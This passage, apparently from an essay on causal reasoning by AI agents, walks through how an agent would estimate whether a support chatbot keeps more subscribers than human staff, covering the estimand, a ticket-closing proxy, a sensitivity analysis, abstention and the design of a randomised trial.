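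These checks cover only recorded causes. The agent assumes that the plan lists every common cause that matters, which nothing in the procedure tests. One Netflix analysis of whether a new kind of entertainment keeps subscribers included a sensitivity check, but it varied only which unusual users to exclude. The estimate stayed stable, but that is no evidence against a hidden cause.

Naming the proxy and stating the assumed link are the least tested steps. The closest evidence is the experiment with altered gene data, where a separate field about the evidence elicited doubts that were missing from the answers. CausalDS tests abstention directly, and models often failed to abstain when they should have. Nobody seems to have tested all five steps together on a request as vague as the manager's.

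### The procedure at the support desk

The agent first proposes an estimand, which is the share of all the company's customers who would still be subscribed twelve months after a switch to the chatbot, minus the share who would still be subscribed at that point if the staff stayed. Customers who give up on the chatbot and phone a human count towards the chatbot's result. The manager can correct any of this before the agent continues.

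The proxy is the share of tickets closed within a day, which was 80% for the chatbot and 60% for the staff in the trial month. To link the proxy to retention, the agent would have to assume that customers whose tickets close equally fast are equally likely to stay, whoever handled them.

With only the ticket log, the agent can't check this link or calculate how badly it would have to fail, so it should not estimate retention and should report the closing rates only as closing rates. It should also ask for the old subscription records. Suppose the manager finds them, they show the same 90% and 70% as before, and the company assigned the trial month's tickets at random. The index then predicts that the chatbot will keep 4 more of every hundred customers who open a ticket. Only one in five customers opens a ticket, so that is 0.8 more of every hundred customers overall.

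In the sensitivity analysis, this gain disappears if one in 25 of the chatbot's customers leaves for reasons unrelated to closing speed. The agent has no data that rule this out, so by its own procedure it still shouldn't tell the manager that the chatbot will keep more customers. It could write: "The chatbot closes tickets faster. If customers value that as much as they did with your staff, you would keep about 0.8 more customers in every hundred. I can't tell whether they will, and a small amount of dissatisfaction with the chatbot would cancel the gain."

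The AI system should then check the log for repeat contacts. The data is already there, and the check takes minutes and could show that the predicted gain disappears. If the gain remains, only a randomised trial can settle the question. With about 1,300 ticket-opening customers in each group, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference in retention. Whether the trial is worth running depends on how likely its result is to change the manager's decision.

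She has to decide this quarter, but she can test the chatbot without waiting a year to switch. She could move most customers to the chatbot and have the staff keep handling a randomly chosen 1,300 of those who open tickets. If the chatbot group's cancellation rate is clearly higher after three months, she can bring the staff back before most of the annual renewals come up.
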